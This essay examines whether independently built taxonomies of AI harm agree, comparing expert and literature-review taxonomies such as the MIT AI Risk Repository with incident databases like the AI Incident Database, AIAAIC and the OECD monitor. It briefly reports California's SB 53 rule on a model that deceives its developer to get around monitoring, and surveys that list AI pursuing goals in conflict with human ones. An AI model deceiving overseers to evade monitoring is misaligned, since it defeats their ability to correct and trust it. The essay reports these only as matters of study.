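# Do independently built taxonomies of AI harm agree, or do they reflect how they were built?

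## What a harm taxonomy is and what agreement between two would show

A harm taxonomy is a set of categories, often arranged in levels, for sorting the harms, risks or hazards of a technology. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered 65 documents that classify AI risks and extracted 1,612 risk categories from them.

People use these lists to decide what to look at. A company testing a chatbot writes test questions under each heading, and the editors of a public database of AI failures tag their records with the headings and count them. Lawmakers write lists of harms into statutes, and the wording determines which events a company has to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several such statutes. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption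 of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, which applies to the most advanced models, also lists a kind of deception that the EU list does not include. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The requirement applies even if no one has been harmed.

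Omissions therefore matter, because few people test for or count a harm that their list has no category for. They are also the norm. Slattery and colleagues merged their 65 documents into a scheme of 24 subdomains and found that the average document mentions eight of them and the most complete mentions 19.

Several researchers question how harm taxonomies are built. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, criticized existing taxonomies for tending to reflect "the goals and biases of their creators" and proposed a new one. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, reports the concern that taxonomies derived from regulation or theory miss how deployed systems actually fail. Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, found that developers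 often take their harm taxonomies from existing benchmarks, and recommended observation and studies with real users instead. If teams working from different material still arrived at the same categories, that would be some reason to trust the categories. Whether they do depends on what each team was classifying and how closely two categories must match to count as the same.

### Five things a taxonomy can sort

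Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much liquid paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. The chatbot's answer is several times too high, the parent gives that dose, and the child is hospitalised with liver damage.

The harm is the liver damage, an outcome that sets back the interests of people or other affected parties. The risk is the possibility of such a harm, usually described by its likelihood and severity. Someone could have described it before the parent typed anything. The hazard, a source or situation that could lead to harm, is a chatbot that gives parents unsafe dosing advice. A failure mode is a way that a system, its makers or its users can go wrong and make harm possible. The model may have confused two strengths of syrup, the company may have released it without checking its medical answers, or the parent may have trusted it over the label on the bottle. The incident is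 the specific event, which happened to a particular child on a particular date.

Published work uses "risk" more loosely than this. Only eight of the 65 documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed define it. Six combine probability with severity or consequence, one multiplies hazard by exposure and vulnerability, and one defines risk as the impact of uncertainty on objectives.

"Incident" causes more practical trouble. Suppose a pharmacist overhears the parent and steps in, so the child never takes the medicine. This is still an incident under the rules of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures, because something independent of the system broke the chain of events, which makes it a near harm (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). It would be a hazard under the definitions written for the OECD, an intergovernmental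 body that runs its own incident monitor, because those require actual harm for an incident (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). Under the database's rules, there would usually be no near harm if the chatbot's own safety check had blocked the answer, and a wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually an "issue" or a product error.

Rules like these change the totals. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository, a collection of AI and algorithmic incidents and controversies. Both showed a steep rise in cases, but their numbers differed substantially. Hoffmann and Frase attributed this to different definitions of harm and different ways of collecting cases.

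### Disagreements that are not disagreements

Taxonomies can appear to conflict when they are only sorting different things. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) codes each of 1,331 reported incidents involving children twice, once for the harm and once for the failure mode. In one incident, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of crisps as a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. The harm is coded as loss of rights and freedoms, and the failure mode as a failure of robustness and reliability. If two teams had published these codes as separate taxonomies, a reader might have concluded that the teams disagreed about the case.

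Sidhu and colleagues point out that some taxonomies classify why an incident occurred and others classify what harm it did, so a database can use both at once. They think someone eventually has to reconcile competing legal definitions, however, because a legal definition determines who owes what to whom.

Slattery and colleagues had the same difficulty merging their 65 documents into one scheme. Categories for how or why a risk arises did not fit with categories for particular hazards and harms, so they built two taxonomies, one of causes and one of "domains". The domain taxonomy still mixes hazards with harms. The paracetamol case could go under "false or misleading information" (what the chatbot produced), "overreliance and unsafe use" (what the parent did) or "lack of capability or robustness" (what was wrong with the model). No subdomain is named for bodily injury. Abercrombie and colleagues,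 who set out to classify harms separately from causes and risks, include "physical" among their nine main types. Slattery and colleagues classify injury by its source, so comparing only the headings would wrongly suggest that they had overlooked it.

### How people build a taxonomy

The standard account of how to build a taxonomy comes from information systems research, in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013). The builder chooses a sorting principle and a set of stopping rules, then examines some objects or some theory, drafts categories and tests them against the stopping rules, repeating until the categories meet those rules. Applied to AI harm, this procedure involves six choices, and the builder's method affects each one.

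People who build harm taxonomies start from different kinds of material. Experts and literature reviewers work from published arguments about what could go wrong. Incident researchers use databases of reported events, mostly from the news. Others code transcripts of conversations between people and chatbots. A fourth group collects users' accounts of what happened to them from surveys, complaints or online posts. Each kind of material makes some harms easy to see and hides others. For example, a published argument can describe a catastrophe that has never happened, which no transcript will contain.

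Builders must next choose the unit that receives a category, which may be a risk statement, an event, a message or a post. Even databases of events define their units differently. As *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes, the AI Incident Database groups several public reports into one incident record, AIAAIC records controversies as well as incidents, and the OECD's monitor includes hazards. Builders must also decide how many categories one unit may have. Abercrombie and colleagues let annotators list every harm they see in an incident. Jiao and colleagues allow one harm to the individual and one to the wider population. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, even when two would fit, as with AI-generated disinformation. Any resulting percentage depends on these rules.

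The sorting principle, which Nickerson and colleagues call the meta-characteristic, is the question that every category must help to answer. They derive it from the taxonomy's purpose and its expected users. They illustrate this with computer platforms. For buyers who care about processing power, the builder sorts the platforms by processor, memory and the efficiency of the operating system. For buyers who care about what they can do with the machine, the builder sorts by the user interface and the number of applications that can run at once. The two taxonomies differ even though they cover the same computers, and neither is mistaken. The *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025), built from two large public collections of chatbot conversations, explicitly sorts by what the user is asking of the AI system and leaves potential harms for a separate layer of analysis. Sorting the same conversations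 by harm would produce different categories.

Builders can start from categories fixed in advance (top-down) or derive them from the material (bottom-up), though Nickerson and colleagues encourage moving between the two. A common shortcut is seeding, which means starting from an older taxonomy's categories and revising them. Slattery and colleagues did this and acknowledge the drawback that the existing framework becomes a "lens" through which the builder sees everything else.

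A taxonomy needs enough categories to distinguish different cases, but not so many that they overwhelm the people who use it. The level of detail also affects how similar two taxonomies look, since almost any two lists will match if their headings are broad enough.

Last, the builder needs a rule for when to stop. The *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* used saturation, the point at which more data yields no new high-level categories. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) applies a moral test to each of its 66 harm types, based on whether removing the type would leave some ethically important harm that nobody could express without loss of meaning. One of the rules that Nickerson and colleagues suggest is that every category must contain at least one object. If the objects are incidents, this rule removes every category of harm that has not yet occurred.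 If they are published risk statements, such a category stays as long as one author has written about the harm. Nickerson and colleagues accept that different stopping rules may give somewhat different taxonomies, because they aim for a useful taxonomy and do not believe there is a single correct one.

The 66-type scheme and the taxonomy of Abercrombie and colleagues show how much these choices can affect a taxonomy's structure. Both draw on more than 1,500 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, but they organize harms differently. Abercrombie and colleagues use nine main types, including autonomy, reputation and the environment. The 66-type scheme first divides harms to individuals from harms to systems such as environments and infrastructure.

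It is often hard to tell which choice caused a difference. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, reviewed 164 articles on taxonomies in information systems and found that researchers apply the established methods inconsistently and often do not report clearly what they did. Documentation is no better in work on AI risk, where 25 of the 65 documents in Slattery and colleagues' review do not explain their method in any detail.

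### Topics, boundaries and emphasis

Two taxonomies agree on topics if they mention the same kinds of harm somewhere. They agree on boundaries if they divide cases into the same groups. They agree on emphasis if they give each kind of harm a similar share of attention or of cases.

Two taxonomies can have the same headings and still classify cases differently. In an invented example, two teams each publish a list with three headings: misinformation, privacy and physical harm. The first team uses List A to file each case by what the system did. The second uses List B to file each case by its worst result, and its privacy heading covers both a person's private life and their reputation. Both teams receive the same five cases.

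| Case | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a parent a toxic dose and the child falls ill | Misinformation | Physical harm |
| A chatbot invents a criminal record for a real man, whose neighbours shun him | Misinformation | Privacy |
| A chatbot gives out a woman's address and a stalker attacks her | Privacy | Physical harm |
| A chatbot tells thousands of voters the wrong polling day | Misinformation | Misinformation |
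| A delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian | Physical harm | Physical harm |

Lists A and B agree perfectly on topics but hardly at all on boundaries, since no two cases that share a heading in List A share one in List B. These different boundaries distort the emphasis: team A will report that 60% of AI harm is misinformation, and team B that 60% is physical, from the same evidence. Shares of cases are therefore hard to compare until someone has checked the boundaries. Two teams with identical boundaries can still differ in emphasis if one reads newspapers and the other reads chat logs.

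Real comparisons mostly stop at topics. The usual tool is a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. Abercrombie and colleagues published a simple one, with their nine harm types as rows and nine taxonomies, including their own, as columns. Psychological harm earns a tick in eight columns and environmental harm in four. Since the rows are their own types, the table cannot show a topic that they left out and everyone else included. Nor do the ticks record boundaries. Reputational harm has a tick for both AIAAIC and the OECD, and AIAAIC treats it as one type, whoever suffers it. In the OECD definition of an incident, Perset and Aranda place reputational harm to individuals under violations of rights, and reputational harm to organisations under harm to property. (An annex to the same paper lists reputational harm as a type of its own, so the boundary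 moves even within one document.)

Two taxonomies are unlikely to draw exactly the same boundaries, because even people applying the same codebook (the written definitions and rules for assigning categories) don't agree on every case. Jiao and colleagues had two coders sort incidents independently and measured their agreement on a random sample of 150 with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, both below the 0.80 conventionally required for firm conclusions. The coders disagreed most where the categories themselves are contestable, such as between improper and malicious use. Coder agreement is a sensible benchmark for comparing two taxonomies, since they are unlikely to agree with each other more than coders using a single taxonomy do.

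If harms fall into kinds that any careful builder would find, taxonomies should cover the same topics even when their builders never used one another's lists. The boundaries between categories should match about as well as the labels of two coders using the same codebook. Emphasis could still vary, but someone who knew how each source collects its cases could predict and correct for the differences.

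If taxonomies mostly reflect how they were built, shared topics should appear mainly among those derived from the same earlier taxonomy. Category boundaries should depend on purpose, so teams writing for the same audience should draw similar boundaries even when their material differs, while a change of audience should change the boundaries even when the material is the same. Emphasis should shift whenever a team changes its source or unit of analysis, even if the harms people experience stay the same.

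Agreement on topics is the weakest of these tests, because both answers predict a good deal of it. Almost any list of bad things that can happen to people will include injury and loss of money, and seeding adds further matches. Comparing boundaries separates the two answers better but takes more work, because someone has to classify the same cases with both taxonomies. The answer could also differ across the three tests. Taxonomies could agree on which harms exist while their boundaries and proportions still depend on who built them and what material they used.

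## Taxonomies built by experts and literature reviews

Experts build a harm taxonomy by reasoning from what they know about a technology to what could go wrong with it. They read earlier research, propose harms, and group them until the groups seem distinct and nobody can think of an obvious omission. Literature reviewers search for lists that other people have written and sort the entries. Both experts and reviewers categorize harms that could happen, without having to show that they have happened.

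### Two early lists

The best-known list came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) published it as *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, and a revised version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, appeared in 2022. Slattery and colleagues counted 1,106 citations of the first paper and 668 of the second by November 2025, making them the most cited and third most cited documents in their review.

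The 2022 version divides the risks of language models into six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as a model leaking someone's private data
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms, such as misplaced trust in a chatbot that seems human
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

These areas classify harm by different criteria. "Malicious uses" is defined by who is at fault, "misinformation" by what the model produced, and "environmental" by what is damaged. If a fraudster has a chatbot write fake investment advice, a coder could reasonably choose either misinformation or malicious uses.

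*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2023) covers algorithmic systems in general and derives its categories from a review of computing research. "Sociotechnical" means that the harm comes from a system together with the people and institutions around it. The paper sorts these harms into five types. Representational harms are demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of a group. Allocative harms are unfair decisions about who gets a job, a loan or some other resource. Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some groups than for others. Interpersonal harms arise between people, as when someone uses a tool to stalk a former partner. Social system harms affect a whole society, for instance through false information or environmental damage.

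The two lists have quite different headings, but their topics overlap heavily. Shelby and colleagues use three types for harms that the DeepMind team put mostly into one area, discrimination. Slattery and colleagues coded both lists against their own 24 subdomains. The Shelby list included ten of them, and the 2022 DeepMind list included nine of those ten, missing only loss of human agency. This comparison probably overstates the overlap, because the 24 subdomains derive from the DeepMind list.

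### How the MIT AI Risk Repository gathers its material

The repository is the largest attempt to combine such lists. The version that Slattery and colleagues published in *Patterns* in March 2026 covers 74 documents, nine more than the earlier edition, and 1,725 risk categories.

The team began in April 2024 by searching Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. A paper matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". With an initial round of citation-chasing and expert suggestions, the search produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers then used ASReview, a program that uses each decision to move likely matches up the queue. The team screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread, reasoning that a long run of irrelevant titles meant little of value remained.

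This shortcut nearly made them miss an important paper. They had chosen four key papers in advance as a check, and one of the four was several thousand places down the queue. After they switched to a different ranking model, it appeared within the first two records.

The reviewers read 91 documents in full and kept 43. The keyword search found 21 of these, citations led to another 13, and experts suggested 9. The 31 documents added since then all came from recommendations, which therefore account for 40 of the repository's 74 documents (54%). Recommendations are a sensible way to find reports that academic indexes miss, but they make the collection depend partly on who knows about the project.

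Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English or were about a single sector or a specific tool. After registering their protocol, they also decided to exclude documents about a single category of risk. That rule would normally exclude a report only about whether AI systems could suffer, so the count for AI welfare measures how often general lists mention the subject and leaves out specialist work on it.

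Some documents in the MIT AI Risk Repository derive their categories from reported incidents rather than expert opinion. Of the nine newest additions described in its *Repository Update* (2025), one uses 499 incidents and another uses 135.

Five of the researchers copied the risks into a shared spreadsheet, keeping the original wording. A heading such as "Privacy risks" counts as one entry, and each subheading beneath it counts as another. A document that divides its risks into many narrow categories therefore contributes more entries than one that covers the same risks under a few broad headings.

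### Fitting the entries into an existing taxonomy

The team built categories from the entries using best-fit framework synthesis, a method for combining many studies quickly. Reviewers first decide what the new taxonomy is for, then choose the published taxonomy that best suits that purpose and try to place every entry in it. They look for themes among the entries that do not fit and revise the taxonomy to include them by rewording a category, adding one or rearranging the structure. They then code the entries again with the revised version, and repeat this until every relevant entry has a place.

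The team did this for each of its two taxonomies. For the taxonomy of causes, it started from Yampolskiy (2016), *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies dangerous systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and how (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment or through the system's own development). Under that scheme, using a language model to write fake news for political gain is a deliberate cause after deployment.

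Three rounds of revision turned this into a causal taxonomy with three questions: whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option. The reviewers could code 1,480 of the 1,725 entries this way. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans, and classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. More entries concern risks after deployment (62%) than before it (13%).

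These figures describe how authors present risks, not what causes harm in practice, because the coders followed the wording of each entry and tried not to infer beyond it. Slattery and colleagues also concede that many risks come from interactions between people and AI systems, so choosing one or the other as the cause describes those risks poorly.

For hazards and harms, the team started from the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy, which others have also built on. They chose it because researchers cite it often, its categories were among the most comprehensive, and its authors had already revised it over several papers. The entries that did not fit mostly concerned failures and limitations of AI systems, attacks on their security, and competition or poor governance in AI development. The resulting domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The table below lists each domain beside the DeepMind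 area it most resembles, with the percentage of documents that mention each domain or subdomain.

| DeepMind area (2022) | Repository domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination and toxicity (70%) | Unfair discrimination 63%; toxic content 33%; unequal performance across groups 16% |
| Information hazards | Privacy and security (67%) | Loss of privacy 56%; security vulnerabilities and attacks 34% |
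| Misinformation harms | Misinformation (47%) | False or misleading information 37%; loss of consensus reality 16% |
| Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse (73%) | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm 60%; disinformation, surveillance and influence 51%; fraud and targeted manipulation 37% |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction (52%) | Loss of human agency 34%; overreliance and unsafe use 33% |
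| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harm (77%) | Inequality and job quality 44%; power centralization 41%; environmental harm 38%; devaluation of human effort 32%; governance failure 27%; competitive dynamics 21% |
| None | AI system safety, failures and limitations (78%) | Lack of capability or robustness 56%; AI pursuing its own goals 49%; lack of transparency 30%; dangerous capabilities 26%; multi-agent risks 7%; AI welfare and rights 3% |

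The last row is good evidence that a reviewer who starts with an incomplete list can find and fill its large gaps by coding enough material. The DeepMind list had no area for failures and limitations of AI systems, but this became the domain that appears in the most documents and has the most entries, 26% of the total.

The other six rows are less reassuring because each clearly derives from a category in the DeepMind list, and several have almost the same name. Best-fit synthesis directs reviewers' attention to entries that don't fit the existing categories, so they have little reason to redraw a category when an entry fits it tolerably well. The method is therefore a much stronger test of whether topics are missing than of where the boundaries between categories should go.

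The boundary around privacy could easily have been drawn elsewhere. Slattery and colleagues complain that authors use "privacy" both for a model leaking its training data and for freedom from government surveillance. Their scheme puts leaks under privacy and security, but malicious surveillance under malicious actors, next to disinformation campaigns. This makes sense if the reader wants to know who is misbehaving, but a privacy regulator might prefer to keep leaks and surveillance together.

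The team has also not tested whether outsiders would place the same risks in the same categories. A single reviewer coded each entry, with discussion where needed, and the repository has no figure for coder agreement like the one Jiao and colleagues measured for incidents involving children.

### What the document counts measure

On average, about 35% of the documents mention each of the 24 subdomains. The average document still covers eight subdomains. The most complete document now covers 20, and two documents cover only one.

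A document can omit a risk because its authors reject it, never considered it, or were writing about a different subject, so we can't conclude that experts disagree about the other 65%. Thirteen of the 74 documents deal with large language models and ten with generative AI, and their authors have little reason to discuss collisions between fleets of autonomous machines. The counts also treat related papers as separate, including three from the DeepMind team.

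The ranking depends on whether one counts documents or entries. Nearly twice as many documents mention unfair discrimination (63%) as toxic content (33%), but toxic content accounts for more of the entries (8% against 6%). Similarly, competitive dynamics appears in three times as many documents as multi-agent risks (dangers from AI systems interacting with one another), but accounts for only 1% of entries against their 3%. Someone arguing that the literature neglects one of these subjects could accurately cite whichever figure supports the claim.

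AI welfare appears in only two documents and under 1% of entries. Slattery and colleagues regard this as a gap and urge researchers who build future taxonomies to consider the subject. The counts alone can't show whether they are right, since most experts may have left a risk out after considering it and judging it remote.

### Asking experts which risks matter most

A document count also doesn't measure how likely or how serious anyone thinks a risk is. Five of the repository's authors later led a survey on both, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the repository's 24 subdomains, using fixed definitions. The first round took place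 in September 2025 and the next two in October and November, and 214 experts completed all three.

The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

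Under business as usual, three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralization (3.47) and false information (3.44) were so close behind that the order means little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. Under the mitigation scenario, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

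The panel also judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility for acting to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

The probabilities deserve some caution because, as Saeri and colleagues note, specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The levels of harm are also hard to equate. A financial loss of $100 billion and a million deaths both count as catastrophic on the same scale, but they might come about in very different ways. The team had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year.

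The more important limit for comparing taxonomies is that the study measures emphasis within a list it takes as given. Experts could explain their ratings in writing, but they could not use the ratings to add a twenty-fifth risk, merge two risks or divide one. Agreement among the 272 people who rated these 24 categories therefore doesn't show that they endorse the categories.

The grouping can also affect the results. "Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so one worry can take two of the top five places. "Weapons and cyberattacks" also combines a state's autonomous weapons programme with a lone person misusing an ordinary AI tool, which call for quite different responses. The team accepts that such groupings "may have masked important distinctions", and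 that it had to give "distinct labels" to related risks such as disinformation and declining trust in institutions. It kept the 24 categories because a finer division would have made an already long survey unmanageable.

A fixed list can produce nearly meaningless numbers, as it did for AI welfare. The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, but none in which AI systems could be the victims. The experts were told to adapt the column on human rights, which they found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

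The same categories ranked differently depending on the question. All participants, whatever their expertise, also picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth for severity. People may have been reacting to risks outside their own field, or they may have cared about something the severity scale did not capture.

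Ranking risks by how many of the repository's documents mention them would be a poor guide to this panel's priorities. Only 16% of the documents mention loss of consensus reality, in which personalised misinformation leaves people without shared facts, but 21.6% of the experts put it among their top three concerns. Competitive dynamics appears in 21% of documents and ties for the highest severity. The percentages for documents and experts need not match, since mentioning a risk is different from ranking it.

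### Categories for writing tests

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that produces AI benchmarks, needed categories from which people could write test questions. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the consortium's first attempt to define them. The working group's weekly meetings typically drew more than 100 participants. The group also received feedback on its taxonomy and tests from outside specialists, including people at the Antisemitism Policy Trust, the Human Trafficking Foundation and Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse.

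The group classified hazards into 13 categories, including violent crimes, hate, and suicide and self-harm. Seven of the categories had tests, with 43,090 prompts in all. This version covered only adults chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, as typical, malicious or vulnerable users. Vidgen and colleagues described it as a proof of concept and warned against using it to judge whether a system was safe. The full benchmark, AILuminate, followed in December 2024 with 12 hazard categories.

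Slattery and colleagues coded the 2024 taxonomy as covering six of the repository's 24 subdomains. That is below average because MLCommons wrote the list for companies choosing or building models and for bodies that set standards, and a category that nobody could test would have been of little use to them. A tester can ask a chatbot for help with a violent crime and see whether it refuses, but cannot use prompts to find out whether AI has concentrated power in a few companies or whether competition has led developers to release products too early.

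This makes the MLCommons list hard to use as evidence on whether taxonomies agree. Experts produced both this list and the 2022 DeepMind list through deliberation, and both concern language models, but the DeepMind list covers 13 subdomains, compared with six in the MLCommons list. Much of the difference is in slow social and economic effects, which the DeepMind team could discuss without devising a test for them.

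### What experts can foresee

The great advantage of working from arguments is that researchers can describe harms that leave no single event to report. Rising inequality has no specific date, and a data centre's carbon emissions have no identifiable victim, but researchers can reason about them from wage statistics or electricity use. Inequality and job quality are mentioned in 44% of the documents, and environmental harm in 38%.

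Taxonomies based on argument can also include risks that the technology does not yet pose. Almost half the documents mention AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. According to Slattery and colleagues' coding, neither of the two incident-based documents added in December 2025 mentions this risk, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics or governance failure.

Expert lists are weaker on how harm happens in daily life. Someone who hasn't studied users can predict that people will rely too heavily on chatbots, but will find it much harder to predict what people will ask, when in a conversation the advice will go wrong, and whether people will act on it. Experts also tend to write about the systems their field already studies. Slattery and colleagues observe that most of the documents focus on language models and that few consider what happens when AI systems interact, even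 though these systems are becoming more autonomous.

A more basic complaint is that none of this work requires evidence of harm. One author can propose a risk, others can repeat it, and a reviewer will eventually record it as a category that many documents mention. The usual reply is that the whole purpose is to anticipate harm. Slattery and colleagues present the repository as a basis for forecasting risks "that extend beyond current systems", and a list limited to past events could not serve that purpose.

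That reply is a convincing defence of including a category with no cases. It is a much weaker defence of the category's boundaries, since a plausible argument that AI could help someone build a weapon doesn't settle whether weapons belong in the same category as cyberattacks. It doesn't justify how much emphasis a category gets, because the number of authors who expect a harm is not an estimate of how often it will happen.

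Reported incidents can test some expert predictions in a way that published arguments cannot. Experts have warned for years about fraud, discrimination and false information, and these harms should leave victims, dates and complaints behind. Incident reports are less useful for judging the risk of an AI-caused pandemic, because the absence of one so far is weak evidence that it is impossible.

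## Taxonomies built from incident databases

Incident researchers work from reports of harm and rarely see the events themselves. For an event to enter a database, a journalist has to write about it, someone has to find the story, and an editor or a language model has to accept it. Any categories or percentages drawn from the database describe only the events that met these conditions.

### From news story to database entry

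According to Hong Kong police, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million to fraudsters who had used a deepfake to impersonate the firm's chief financial officer on a video call. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the case.

Anyone can submit a news story like this to the database, and its staff also search for new ones. The people who compiled an early dataset for the AI Incident Database opened promising links from the first three pages of Google results and left out hypothetical and academic cases.

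An editor then decides whether the story describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge whether the system helped to cause the event, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. The Arup fraud passes because the employee believed the fake executive. A chatbot outage that only annoys its users normally doesn't qualify as an incident, nor does a model's poor score on a benchmark.

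If the database already covers the event, the editor attaches the new story to the existing entry. Otherwise the editor writes a description of about 500 characters and tags the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. The editor records allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

Sorting incidents by type of harm is a separate job, done mostly by outside groups. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* names three that contributors have applied to its incidents. One comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Another sorts incidents by their technical causes, and the third is the MIT AI Risk Repository's. Coverage has been patchy. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reports that of the more than 750 incidents then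 in the database, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had labels for technical causes.

The number of news reports attached to an incident is a poor measure of its importance. Journalists writing about deepfake scams mention the Arup case so often that the database's editors try to archive every report that mentions it, even in passing.

### What counts as an incident

As of July 2025, there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The three best-known databases differ in their definitions and in who applies them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a study of incidents from two of the three databases, gives AIAAIC's definition, which requires a "sudden" event.

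| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC Repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | A specific event or traceable series of events in which AI helped to cause alleged harm or near harm | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | An event, circumstance or series of events in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm |
| Harm that has not happened | Near harms count as incidents; other potential harms are "issues" | Annotators using its 2024 taxonomy mark each harm as actual or potential | Potential harms are "hazards" |
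| Material | Public reports, mostly English-language news | News, legal documents and research reports | International news |
| Who decides | Human editors | Human reviewers | Language models |

The OECD monitor is the only one of the three that runs automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a company called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day. One OpenAI model filters out those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then classify the individual articles, and the group takes the most common label. For example, a group first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. Another model writes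 the title and summary, chooses the type of harm and the severity, and merges entries that seem to describe the same event.

This produces many entries quickly. In July 2026 the OECD listed about 16,358 incidents and hazards. Its methodology page gives two different figures for the daily intake, "around 10" and an average of 30. The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A crash that returns to the news when a court reaches a verdict could therefore count twice. An editor at the AI Incident Database would add the verdict to the original entry.

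One of the monitor's entries from July 2026 is an open letter in which hundreds of economists and technology leaders warned that AI could cause large-scale job losses. Atherton and McGregor's rules would normally exclude it, because a forecast is not an event. The letter is useful to someone following public concern about AI, but it should not add to a count of people harmed.

### The CSET framework and what it leaves out

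Hoffmann and Frase wrote CSET's framework after the centre had annotated about 100 incidents. For a case to count as AI harm, the framework requires an AI system, an affected person or other entity, a "harm event" or "harm issue", and a direct link between that event or issue and what the system did. In a harm event the harm definitely occurred, whereas in a harm issue it did not but reasonably could have. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, which is a type of harm issue. If the junction is empty, it is still a harm issue, because the same fault could injure someone next time.

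The framework also separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost money, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a breach of privacy. Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators agreed more readily about tangible harm, and most readily about death. They disagreed over cases such as a Scottish football club's automated camera that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

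Two of the framework's examples fail its test even though both are in the AI Incident Database. In 2017 an AI-powered metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had not set its brakes after maintenance. The AI did not cause the crash, so CSET does not count it as an AI harm. The second example is a formula for estimating kidney function that included an adjustment for race and underestimated the risk to Black patients in the United States. It was used for decades and probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. The formula is directly linked to harm, but CSET's definition of AI for this database excludes simple formulas. AIAAIC also covers algorithms and automation, so it would not exclude the formula for that reason.

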